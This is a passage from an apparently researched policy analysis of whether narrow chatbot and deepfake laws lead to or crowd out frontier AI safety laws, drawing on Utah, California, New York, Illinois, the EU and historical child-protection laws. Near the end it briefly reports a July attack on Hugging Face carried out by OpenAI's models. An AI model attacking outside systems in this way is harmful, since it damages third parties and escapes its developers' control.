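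PRIA and a second tracker, FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), both date the circling to February 5, before the memo, so the memo can't have caused it. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places the memo a few days before the circling. Earlier pressure might have caused the circling, because Axios' *Scoop* reports that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill.

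Utah's own leaders had doubts too. In January, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore told reporters that the bill might influence how companies build models, while Utah had preferred to regulate how they use them (KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026)). Fiefia denied that the bill would affect development. It set no design rules, but a company that had to publish its safety tests might well change how it built its models.

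House Speaker Mike Schultz later told the Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids". He had earlier said he could understand the administration's concern about states legislating on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Both remarks were about the bill's frontier AI provisions. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had promised some protection for state child-safety laws, but that did not help HB 286, which also covered catastrophic risk.

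Fiefia had tried to use the bill's child-safety provisions to win support for all of it. On the House floor he described a teenager named Adam who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after heavy use of AI-driven platforms asked the state's leaders to revive the bill. A poll for Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both wanted AI safety laws, found that more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported each component of the bill. If the poll is roughly right, the bill did not fail for lack of public support.

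A frontier bill without the child-safety section probably would not have done better in Utah, because the White House and the state's leaders would have had the same objections. The combined bill's failure is therefore weak evidence against bundling in general. It does show that a popular child-safety section may not protect a frontier section from determined opponents who can block the bill.

### The chatbot bill in the same session

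Blocking HB 286 was politically easier for Utah's leaders because Fiefia had also introduced HB 438, a separate bill on companion chatbots. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move HB 438 forward while it continued to study HB 286.

HB 438 was much closer to the chatbot laws in other states. It would have required operators to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The final version would have required them to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, according to an automated summary from the Better Utah Institute. An earlier version required hourly reminders.

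The House passed the bill 68 to 1 on February 20, but the Senate rejected it on March 5, when it got 12 of the 15 votes it needed, with 15 against and two absent (PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026)). Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), which is also an automated summary, reports that opponents thought the definition of a companion chatbot might cover tools for education and mental health. That is plausible, since Article 48 in New York drew similar complaints, but the summary is weak evidence of why 15 senators voted no. The White House memo did not mention HB 438.

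Utah therefore passed neither HB 286 nor HB 438 that session. Members who had expected to protect children through HB 438 gave up the child protection plans in HB 286 and ended up with neither. Separating the subjects helped only the narrowest proposal, a deepfake bill, HB 276. It passed the Senate 23 to 3 and the House 66 to 0, according to PRIA (2026), and the governor signed it on March 24 (LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026)).

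Fiefia, who sponsored the frontier bill, won 69.5 percent of the vote in a June Republican primary against a sitting state senator, Broadband Breakfast reports. Primary voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but his colleagues can at least see that a legislator can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary.

### Separate laws in California and New York

California's legislature addressed present harms and catastrophic risk in separate bills in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier law, and SB 243, a chatbot law, two weeks apart, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill. If the legislature had combined AB 1064 with SB 53, he might have vetoed the frontier rules along with the chatbot rules he objected to. Combining them could also have forced him to accept AB 1064, but he had already vetoed one frontier bill, so the legislature would have been taking a considerable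 risk.

SB 53 won support from child-safety groups without including a child-safety section. Common Sense Media and the others that signed Encode's letter supported the bill because of what they had learned from social media. Sponsors can therefore sometimes gain the extra supporters of a combined bill without its extra opponents. This works better with advocacy groups, which can endorse several bills, than with a legislator who wants something specific in exchange for a vote.

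New York also has separate laws for companion chatbots and catastrophic risk. The legislature passed its first companion chatbot law, Article 47, in May 2025 as part of a budget bill that also covered transportation, economic development and environmental conservation. A member who disliked the chatbot rules would have had to vote against the rest of that bill as well. The RAISE Act passed as its own bill, and Hochul could demand changes to it without reopening the chatbot rules. But because the RAISE Act was separate, nothing else in the bill discouraged her from weakening it.

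California and New York differ from Utah in their politics as well as in the design of their bills. Democrats run both states, so a memo from a Republican White House has less influence there. These cases don't show whether a bundled bill would have passed in either state.

### The European Union's 2026 Omnibus

The EU has gone furthest in putting different AI risks into one statute. Its 2024 AI Act bans some manipulative systems and regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such duties, and legislators added them while the bill was under negotiation. Bundling therefore helped Europe get rules for its most capable models, though those rules were not attached to a child-safety bill.

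In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which tightened one part and delayed another:

| Subject | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | New ban | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties postponed from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Duties postponed | August 2, 2028 |

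The order of events mostly suggests that the ban was not traded for the delay, even though companies got more time on a broad set of duties and the public got a ban on something almost everyone hates. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 without the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added the ban to its position on March 13, 2026 and kept the delay, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Parliament's position also contained a ban and fixed dates for the delay. So when the final negotiations began, neither institution had to accept the delay to get the ban.

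Both institutions had already proposed a ban before those final negotiations, but the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists it among the provisions that first appeared in them. That may be true of the ban's exact wording.

The difficult issue was instead how to assess AI built into regulated products. Talks on April 28 collapsed over it after about twelve hours, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also justifies the delay and the ban separately, attributing the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and the ban to the spread of "nudification" apps.

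Some evidence suggests bargaining. The Next Web reports that the Parliament treated the ban as a red line, so it might have refused to pass the delay alone. In a press release republished as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, the center-right Arba Kokalari, praised the pause in high-risk requirements, while the other, the liberal Michael McNamara, praised the ban. Party groups may have traded support before the Parliament settled its position. Still, the evidence fits two measures sharing a bill better than a trade between the institutions. The delay had to become law before August 2, 2026 to be useful, and legislators who wanted a ban added it to a bill that was going to pass quickly.

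More than forty civil-society groups opposed to the delay signed a letter against the Omnibus in April, but by then defeating the Omnibus would also have meant defeating the ban.

With the Omnibus, the EU acted on sexual deepfakes and postponed other rules on present harms, but left the duties on general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, unchanged. It also strengthened their supervision somewhat. A&O Shearman notes that the AI Office gained exclusive authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect and fine.

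The ban itself is also closer to frontier regulation than the Take It Down Act is. A company that supplies an AI system, even one with other purposes, breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the banned material with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The listed safeguards include training the model to refuse and filtering its output, and the company has to consider how users might get around them. Legislators could write a similar rule for help with weapons, but it would be harder to enforce because an official can recognize a banned image more easily than dangerous scientific advice.

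### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, combines a very wide range of measures in one bill. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), it would include most of KOSA and nearly all of the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act. It would create a duty of care for AI developers and a federal system for evaluating models above certain capability or risk thresholds. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Other provisions concern copyright, political bias and who pays for data centers' electricity.

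Each part of the draft attracts supporters, such as musicians who want control over digital copies of their voices, but also opponents, some of them powerful. Under the draft, training AI on copyrighted work without permission would not be fair use, whereas the White House believes such training is legal. A website with no interest in frontier models would have reason to fight the bill over Section 230 alone.

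A bill this broad can be hard to pass because each part may lose votes. Suppose it has ten main parts, and a senator has a 90 percent chance of finding each one tolerable. If those chances are independent and one intolerable part is enough for a no vote, the probability that the senator supports the bill is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Senators make trades, so the true figure could be higher, but adding a part still helps the bill pass only if it wins more votes than it loses.

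Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form and expected some parts to return in narrower bills. The White House's June offer to senators included KOSA and the NO FAKES Act but reportedly not her system for evaluating advanced models. When a combined bill is split up, its popular sections can advance without the frontier rules they were meant to help pass.

### When each design has worked

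Bundled bills have passed when they were attached to legislation that lawmakers already had to finish, as with New York's budget and the EU's Omnibus. The AI Act had no such deadline, but it was far enough along that adding general-purpose models was easier than starting a new law. In each case, the people who could have blocked the bill wanted other parts of it enough to accept the addition. Fiefia had no deadline to help him and nothing that the White House wanted.

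Separate laws have passed where a majority and the governor would accept each one on its own, as in California and New York. Illinois passed its frontier law without a chatbot law. Separating the laws protects a child-safety law from a fight over frontier rules and a frontier law from free-speech objections to chatbot rules, but it doesn't help a frontier bill that lacks the votes to pass.

A bundled law can also lose some of its parts after it passes and keep others. HB 286 had a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would stand. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Utah could have kept the child protection plan but probably not most of the public safety plan.

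Fiefia has said he will refine HB 286, and he can bring it back in the Utah Senate in 2027. HB 438 fell only three votes short there, so a narrower definition might be enough to pass it as a separate bill. Adding the frontier rules to it would give the 15 senators who voted against it another reason to vote no.

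## What earlier child-protection laws led to

Most laws on chatbots and deepfakes are only a few years old, so nobody can say yet what they will lead to. The effects of older efforts to protect children from new products can be traced over decades. Six of these efforts are relevant to the dispute about AI, and the same questions apply to each: what the narrow measure did, whether and how a broader law followed, and what else could explain the result.

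### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. No law required the company to test the mixture for toxicity, and it checked only the flavor, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

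President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, eight months after the first deaths. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also covered cosmetics and medical devices and authorized factory inspections, according to FDA's *Part II*.

This is probably the best-known case of harm to children leading to a broad law, but it fits the stepping-stone claim poorly. After the deaths, Congress passed a general law it had been considering since 1933, without first passing a narrower one on children's medicines. The case does support Leicht's hope that reformers can use a tragedy to pass something broad.

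Soon after the Act passed, David Cavers, a legal scholar who had helped draft the 1933 bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the fight was over how much it would contain. He credited the deaths with one major provision, a licensing system for new drugs. The original drafters had not proposed one, and Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted it. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a narrow, separate bill requiring official clearance of new drugs, and the Senate passed it without debate. A House committee then added a fuller version to the general bill, and it became the Act's strictest drug rule.

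Another narrow bill weakened the Act. Earlier versions would have let the FDA police false advertising, but the FTC wanted to keep that power. In March 1938 Congress passed the Wheeler-Lea Act, which strengthened the FTC's powers over advertising. However, a first offender would usually face only an order to stop, unless the product was dangerous or the government could prove an intent to deceive. After that law passed, the tougher advertising rules in the earlier versions had no chance of becoming law.

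Cavers also thought the industries expected some bill to pass and tried to keep it narrow while persuading the public that it was acceptable. Companies that back mild chatbot bills may be making a similar calculation.

The FDA's history credits public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress, but Cavers remembered that the public hardly knew the bill existed. The New York Times put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Both accounts could be partly right, since people could be horrified by the deaths without following the bill. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* gives much of the credit to a report by the secretary of agriculture that presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law.

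### The British children's code and its California copy

Britain is a better test because the narrow rule came first. In 2018 Parliament told the data-protection regulator to write a design code for online services that children were likely to use. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for it. The code has 15 standards, including strong privacy settings by default, and companies had to follow it from September 2021. That summer, YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers and Instagram began making new accounts for younger teenagers private.

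The Online Safety Act, which also protects adults, followed in 2023. Its test of whether children are likely to use a service comes from the code's legal basis. Kidron and other supporters of the code also worked on the Act.

But experience with the code can't explain why the government wanted the Act. Ministers published their plan for a duty of care in April 2019, more than two years before companies had to comply with the code. Earlier that year, the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, had blamed her death on material she saw on social media, and the news coverage put ministers under great pressure. The code may have influenced the Act's wording and shown that companies would change their products, but the Act would very likely have passed without it.

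The Act also became narrower on its way through Parliament. In November 2022 the government dropped duties concerning content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics had called them a threat to free speech. Concern about children was enough to keep the corresponding protections for them, but not to save the broader duties.

California copied the code in 2022, in a law that Assemblymember Buffy Wicks helped write. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on one of the main requirements, that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it would make companies give opinions about speech and act as censors for the state.

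That ruling could make later AI laws harder to defend, because a developer might cite it against the risk assessments in SB 1119 or even SB 53. California could answer that SB 53's assessments cover what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a weapon, and not whether lawful speech harms someone. Still, the attempt to extend the British code gave opponents of risk assessments a precedent they didn't have before.

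### Matching images of child abuse and terrorism

In 2009 the computer scientist Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint called a hash. Nonprofits keep lists of hashes of known child abuse images, and a website can compare each upload with the lists. According to *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020), Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. American law requires companies to report these images if they find them but doesn't require them to search for them.

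Companies were reluctant to do the same for terrorist propaganda. The civil liberties group CDT pointed out that publishing an image of child abuse is illegal in any context, whereas a terrorist video may appear in a news report. One executive feared that once governments heard of a shared database, "they would all come knocking". European legislators threatened to regulate after attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the end of 2016 the largest companies had announced a database. Vice reported that it was the industry's first attempt to use this kind of technology against terrorist content. The database, run by an industry body called the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), contained hashes of about 390,000 distinct items in 2023 (GIFCT, 2024).

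Since 2022, a broader law has given platforms in the European Union one hour to remove terrorist content after receiving an official order. The law doesn't require them to use automated tools, but Douek has argued that rules like it make the voluntary database effectively mandatory.

A working tool made it easier for governments to demand action and harder for companies to claim it was impossible. The attacks would probably have led to some removal rule anyway, so the child-protection work mainly determined the rule's form. The extension to terrorist content also had limits. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* notes that databases of child abuse material often contain millions of hashes, while those for terrorist content remain comparatively small, partly because whether a post breaks a rule often depends on context.

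The same kind of reuse now helps with deepfakes. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn expected platforms to comply with the Take It Down Act by adapting their systems for removing child abuse, terrorist and copyrighted material. But in each case a company looks for unwanted files on its own service. Hashes, which identify copies of known pictures, can't help anyone find out whether a model could design a pathogen.

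### Children's privacy without general privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) was supposed to precede broader legislation. In June 1998 the FTC reported on a survey of more than 1,400 commercial websites, concluded that self-regulation had not taken hold, and asked Congress for a law on children's data. Congress passed COPPA four months later. It requires websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information.

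The FTC intended to make wider proposals. An official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1998) saw "a need for broader recommendations" but said the FTC was not ready to make them. In 1999 most commissioners preferred to give self-regulation more time, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online*. One commissioner disagreed and pointed out that bipartisan bills were already pending in both chambers. The FTC asked for a general online privacy law in 2000, but by then Congress had dealt with children's privacy separately. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such a law.

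Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. In December 2025, House leaders again planned to finish a children's package first and take up general privacy in the spring, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*. House Republicans released a draft bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. By September, experts thought a law was highly unlikely that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Grande (2026) expected the next Congress to return to children's data and still face old obstacles (*How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*).

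COPPA may have contributed to this by removing children, the most sympathetic victims, from the debate over general privacy. It also gave companies an easy way to limit their duties, since many set a minimum age of 13 and left the service unchanged for everyone older. The FTC tightened its COPPA rules in 2013 and 2025, but those changes protected only children.

Other explanations are at least as good. Congress was already regulating privacy one subject at a time, with a law on video rentals in 1988 and one on health records in 1996. The parties also disagree about preemption. Kerry (2026) argues in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that the SECURE Data Act made bipartisan agreement harder, partly because it would broadly override state laws. Nearly two dozen states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft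 Privacy Bill*. So COPPA did not end the demand for general privacy rules, and the states' success in passing their own complicated a federal bargain.

### What the tobacco companies wrote down

Researchers mostly have to guess why AI companies support child-safety bills, but they can study the tobacco industry's motives in internal documents that lawsuits made public in the 1990s. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, concluded from these documents that the industry began its youth programs in the 1980s to forestall laws that would restrict it. The programs presented smoking as a choice for adults and did not discuss its health dangers.

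UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes a review of nearly 500 documents. A 1991 Philip Morris document listed, as a measure of success, a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities". In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programs as legislative tools. The researchers found no industry studies of whether the programs stopped anyone from smoking.

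Tobacco companies also supported some laws. *Tobacco Industry "Youth Smoking Prevention" Programs* (2002), a bulletin from the campaign group Essential Action, lists minimum-age laws among the measures the industry backed while it fought more effective ones. In 1992 Congress told states to ban tobacco sales to people under 18 and enforce the ban, or risk losing some federal money. Some state laws on youth access also prevented cities from passing stricter rules, and Congress has considered the same kind of trade for AI.

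The tobacco companies' documents are very good evidence of what the companies wanted, but much weaker evidence that the strategy worked. Landman and colleagues found that the industry used its youth smoking prevention programs worldwide to fight taxes, indoor smoking bans and marketing limits. But Californians raised their cigarette tax in 1988, and many cities and states banned smoking indoors over the next two decades. The industry's money and its denial of the health evidence could also explain much of the delay in federal regulation.

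Concern for children eventually helped bring about a broad tobacco law. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, and its commissioner, David Kessler, justified the claim by calling nicotine addiction a pediatric disease. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such authority. Congress granted it in 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which also regulates cigarettes sold to adults. Philip Morris supported the act, so even this broad law may have been partly a concession. The youth programs may have delayed federal regulation, but they didn't prevent it.

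### The Communications Decency Act

Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to keep pornography away from children online, but the law ended up protecting websites. It made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) because websites had no reliable and affordable way to check ages, so the rules would have suppressed much that adults had a right to read.

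Section 230 was part of the same Act and survived. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had written it as an alternative to the indecency rules, to encourage websites to moderate content themselves. Courts soon read it as broadly protecting websites from lawsuits over what users post. Families who sue social media companies over harm to children still have to overcome that protection.

The indecency rules probably did not cause Section 230, though it became law alongside them. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that an online service could be liable for users' posts because it moderated some of them, and Cox and Wyden wanted to reverse that. The House approved their proposal 420 to 4, so it might well have passed alone. No broad child-protection law followed. Congress passed a narrower ban on material harmful to minors in 1998, but courts blocked that too.

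Something similar could happen with AI. If Congress accepted a trade like the White House's June offer, companies could challenge the child-safety duties as limits on speech, but they would have no reason to challenge the preemption. Courts might then strike down the duties that had won over hesitant senators and leave the preemption that companies wanted. Congress could prevent this with a clause that voids both parts if courts strike down either one. The risk is lower for age checks on pornography, which the Supreme Court upheld in a Texas case in 2025, than for a duty of care like KOSA's.

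### What separates extension from stalling

The table compares two features that could explain the different outcomes. One is whether anyone had a broader proposal ready when public concern was high. The other is whether the narrow measure could also work for people or harms outside its original subject.

| Case | Broader proposal ready? | Measure usable more widely? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
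| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes, since 1933 | Yes, safety checks suit any new drug | General law within a year |
| British children's code | Yes, from 2019 | Partly | Broader law, with less for adults than planned |
| Image-matching | No, but the tool existed | Yes | Voluntary database, then an EU law on removal |
| COPPA | No, the FTC was not ready | No, it relies on parents' consent | No general federal law by late 2026 |
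| Tobacco sales and youth programs | Yes, including taxes and marketing limits | No, they concern only minors | Federal regulation in 2009 |
| Communications Decency Act | No | No, it burdened adults' speech | Indecency rules fell and Section 230 survived |

Whether a proposal was ready helps explain why Congress acted broadly in 1938 and narrowly in 1998. It doesn't explain tobacco, where health groups had many proposals but lost for years to a rich industry. In this respect, AI looks more like 1938, because three states have frontier AI laws and Congress has a detailed bill it could take up after a disaster.

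The other feature, whether a law's requirements depend on the user's age, fits the cases better. COPPA and the limits on cigarette sales applied only below a certain age, so companies could comply for children and carry on as before with everyone else. A ban on selling cigarettes to a 15-year-old even implies that selling them to adults is acceptable. Drug safety checks and image hashes don't depend on the user's age. The parental controls and time limits in chatbot laws do, as COPPA does, while independent audits and testing before release could be useful more widely.

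Broader regulation also required continued pressure after the first concession. European governments kept asking companies for more after they set up the terrorism database, and lawsuits against tobacco companies exposed the purpose of their youth programs. The FTC, by contrast, gave up on general privacy legislation soon after proposing it.

Six cases can't establish any of this. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, more than the number of cases, and features that fit are easy to find once the outcomes are known. The cases also come from different countries and industries.

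A bigger problem is that people remember these cases because of how they turned out. Plenty of tragedies produce no law, even though scholars commonly observe that new regulatory laws follow tragedies, as Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. Before 1937, dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people while the same food and drug bill was pending, and Congress had not acted.

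In a hypothetical set of 100 narrow laws, 10 lead to a broad one. If historians write about eight of those 10 and only two of the other 90, a reader will think that narrow laws lead to broad ones 80 percent of the time, not 10 percent. Books about corporate manipulation can give the opposite impression by concentrating on reforms that companies delayed.

Some less famous child-protection laws were followed by broader regulation, however. In 1956 Congress required refrigerator doors to open from the inside, because children had suffocated in discarded refrigerators. It later passed laws on dangerous toys and child-resistant packaging, and in 1972 it created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over enforcement of all these laws and covered most household products. A fairer test would take every child-protection law Congress passed in a given period, including the forgotten ones,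 and follow each for about 20 years.

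## Whether places with narrow laws went on to pass frontier laws

For AI, researchers can already check what every state that passed a narrow law, including the obscure ones, did next, but most of these laws are recent. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, date the first ones to 2019, when California, Texas and Virginia acted against deepfakes.

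The table shows the three states with frontier AI laws and four with only narrow ones. It relies on Gluck and Fryc for which states have a chatbot law and on the American Enterprise Institute for frontier laws.

| State | First deepfake law | First chatbot law | First frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2019 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| New York | 2020 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
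| Illinois | 2023 | None | July 2026 |
| Texas | 2019 | None | None |
| Virginia | 2019 | None | None |
| Washington | 2023 | 2026 | None |
| Oregon | 2024 | 2026 | None |

All three states with frontier AI laws passed a deepfake law first. That order is unsurprising because sexual deepfakes were causing harm years before any legislator proposed a frontier bill. Texas and Virginia passed deepfake laws as early as California did and still have no frontier law.

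The chatbot laws are more informative. Among the states with frontier laws, only New York passed a chatbot law first, about seven months earlier. California signed its frontier law two weeks before its chatbot law, and Illinois had no chatbot law. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah also passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and none has a frontier law.

Frontier laws may also influence narrow ones. California and New York both passed stricter chatbot laws after their frontier laws. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed New York's on October 28 amid growing warnings about existential risks from AI, so alarm about frontier models could have helped a child-safety bill.

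### What chance alone would produce

A supporter of the stepping-stone claim could point out that every state with a frontier law also has a deepfake law. But so does almost every other state. Ballotpedia's count rose from 47 states in May 2026 to 49 by July 30, as Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reports. If someone drew three states at random, the chance that all three had a deepfake law would be

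(49/50) × (48/49) × (47/48) = 94 percent.

With 47 states, it would have been 83 percent. The comparison gets less useful as more states pass deepfake laws, and only one state is now left for comparison. Even if deepfake laws doubled or halved the chance of a frontier law, we could not tell from these numbers.

Chatbot laws allow a better comparison because 35 states lack one. Of the 15 states on Gluck and Fryc's list, two have a frontier law (13 percent), compared with one of the other 35 (3 percent). This difference could be due to chance. If the three states with frontier laws were chosen at random from all 50, at least two would be chatbot states 21 percent of the time. With the narrower list of 12 companion chatbot laws compiled by Tobey and colleagues, the figure is 14 percent.

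Because only three states have frontier laws, the strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers classify one Illinois law, HB 1806, which passed in 2025 and restricts the use of AI in therapy. The Future of Privacy Forum doesn't count HB 1806 as a chatbot law because the law doesn't define chatbots, and it also excludes a similar Nevada law. If both counted, 17 states would have chatbot laws, including all three frontier states, and the probability of that overlap occurring by chance would be only 3 percent. A consistent count would also have to include any similar laws that other states passed in 2026, which would raise that probability.

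None of these figures takes account of which law came first. Four states had chatbot laws when California signed its frontier law, five when New York did, and about 15 when Illinois did. If each new frontier state had been a random pick, the chance that at least one already had a chatbot law would be

1 − (46/50) × (45/50) × (35/50) = 42 percent.

One state did, so the order of the laws gives the stepping-stone claim almost no support. It gives the substitution claim none either.

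### Party control, full-time legislatures and AI companies

Other features of the three states predict frontier laws better than their chatbot laws do. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. They had this control in 16 states in mid-2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures classifies all three legislatures as full-time or nearly so, along with only seven others.

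| Feature | States with it | Frontier states among them | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake law | 49 | 3 | 94% |
| Chatbot law | 15 | 2 | 21% |
| Full Democratic control | 16 | 3 | 3% |
| Full-time or nearly full-time legislature | 10 | 3 | 0.6% |

Both features could matter. A full-time legislature has more staff to draft a technical bill and more time to hear it, so chatbot bills are less likely to crowd it out. Democratic governors have less reason to worry about the White House, whose opposition helped stop Utah's frontier bill. But it is easy to find features that three states share once you know which states they are. All three are also among the six most populous states, and a researcher could find several other shared features.

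Party control may also explain the apparent link between chatbot laws and frontier laws. Nine of the 16 Democratic-controlled states have a chatbot law on Gluck and Fryc's list. Two of those nine have a frontier law, compared with one of the other seven. An overlap at least that large would happen by chance 60 percent of the time, so most of the link disappears when the comparison is limited to Democratic states.

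Republican states have been just as willing to regulate chatbots. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, uses a broader definition and counts companion chatbot or similar laws from that year in eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic ones. He thinks President Trump's December 2025 order, with its exception for child safety, may have encouraged this, though he adds that child safety would probably have attracted a lot of attention anyway. A legislature that responded to the order by passing a chatbot law and no frontier law would look like a case of substitution, even if federal pressure had caused both decisions.

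The presence of AI companies explains less. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois. Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has a chatbot law but no frontier law. A local industry can provide both expert witnesses and lobbyists, so its presence could make a frontier law more or less likely.

### How the frontier laws spread

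The frontier laws influenced one another far more visibly than the narrow laws influenced them. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned New York's RAISE Act with California's law. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

Illinois then copied both. Dougherty reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states hold about 20 percent of the country's population but about 40 percent of its AI market. A large state has more reason to pass such a law, since companies can't easily stop doing business there. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed earlier frontier bills, endorsed the Illinois one and described the process as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for everyone. Anthropic supported the bill too. Illinois legislators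 had a tested template and the support of two leading developers, so they had little need to pass a chatbot law first.

This copying weakens the statistics further. If New York and Illinois passed frontier laws partly because California had, the three laws are not independent pieces of evidence.

### What an event-history study would need

Political scientists usually study the spread of laws with event history analysis, which follows each state year by year until it adopts a policy. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) credits Berry and Berry with introducing the method to this field. Applied to AI, a simple version would be

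log(h / (1 − h)) = a + bN + cX + dY.

Here h is the chance that a state without a frontier law passes one in a given year. N is 1 if the state already has a chatbot law and 0 otherwise. X stands for features of the state such as party control, and Y is the number of other states that already have a frontier law. The stepping-stone claim predicts a positive b, and the substitution claim predicts a negative one.

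Research on state AI laws is mostly descriptive so far. For example, Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo analyzed 319 deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024 and found a fragmented approach concentrated on political and sexual content. They did not estimate whether a deepfake law changes the chance of a later AI law.

An event-history model would not help much yet, because only three states have adopted a frontier law and a common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each factor in the model. Even the simplest comparison is too imprecise to distinguish between a strong stepping-stone effect, a strong substitution effect, and no effect. The odds of having a frontier law are about five times as high in states with a chatbot law, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than half as high to about 60 times as high.

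Legislatures return in January 2027, and researchers could write down their predictions before then. Thirteen states have a chatbot law on Gluck and Fryc's list and no frontier law, and 34 have neither. If ten of these 47 states go on to pass frontier laws, about three should come from the chatbot group by chance. Six or more would come from that group by chance less than 2 percent of the time and would be decent evidence of a link, though researchers would still have to allow for party control. The November elections will help them do that because Democrats won full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. Researchers can see whether those states start passing frontier laws and whether already having a chatbot law makes a difference.

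### Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face

Frontier proposals made a lot of progress in 2026, in large part because of alarming events. The two main ones were Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model it considered too capable at cyberattacks to release publicly, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

The effect of Mythos is clearest in Washington. Bullock says the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. After the Mythos announcement, it issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. On June 12 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to another model, Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Child safety apparently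 played no part in either decision.

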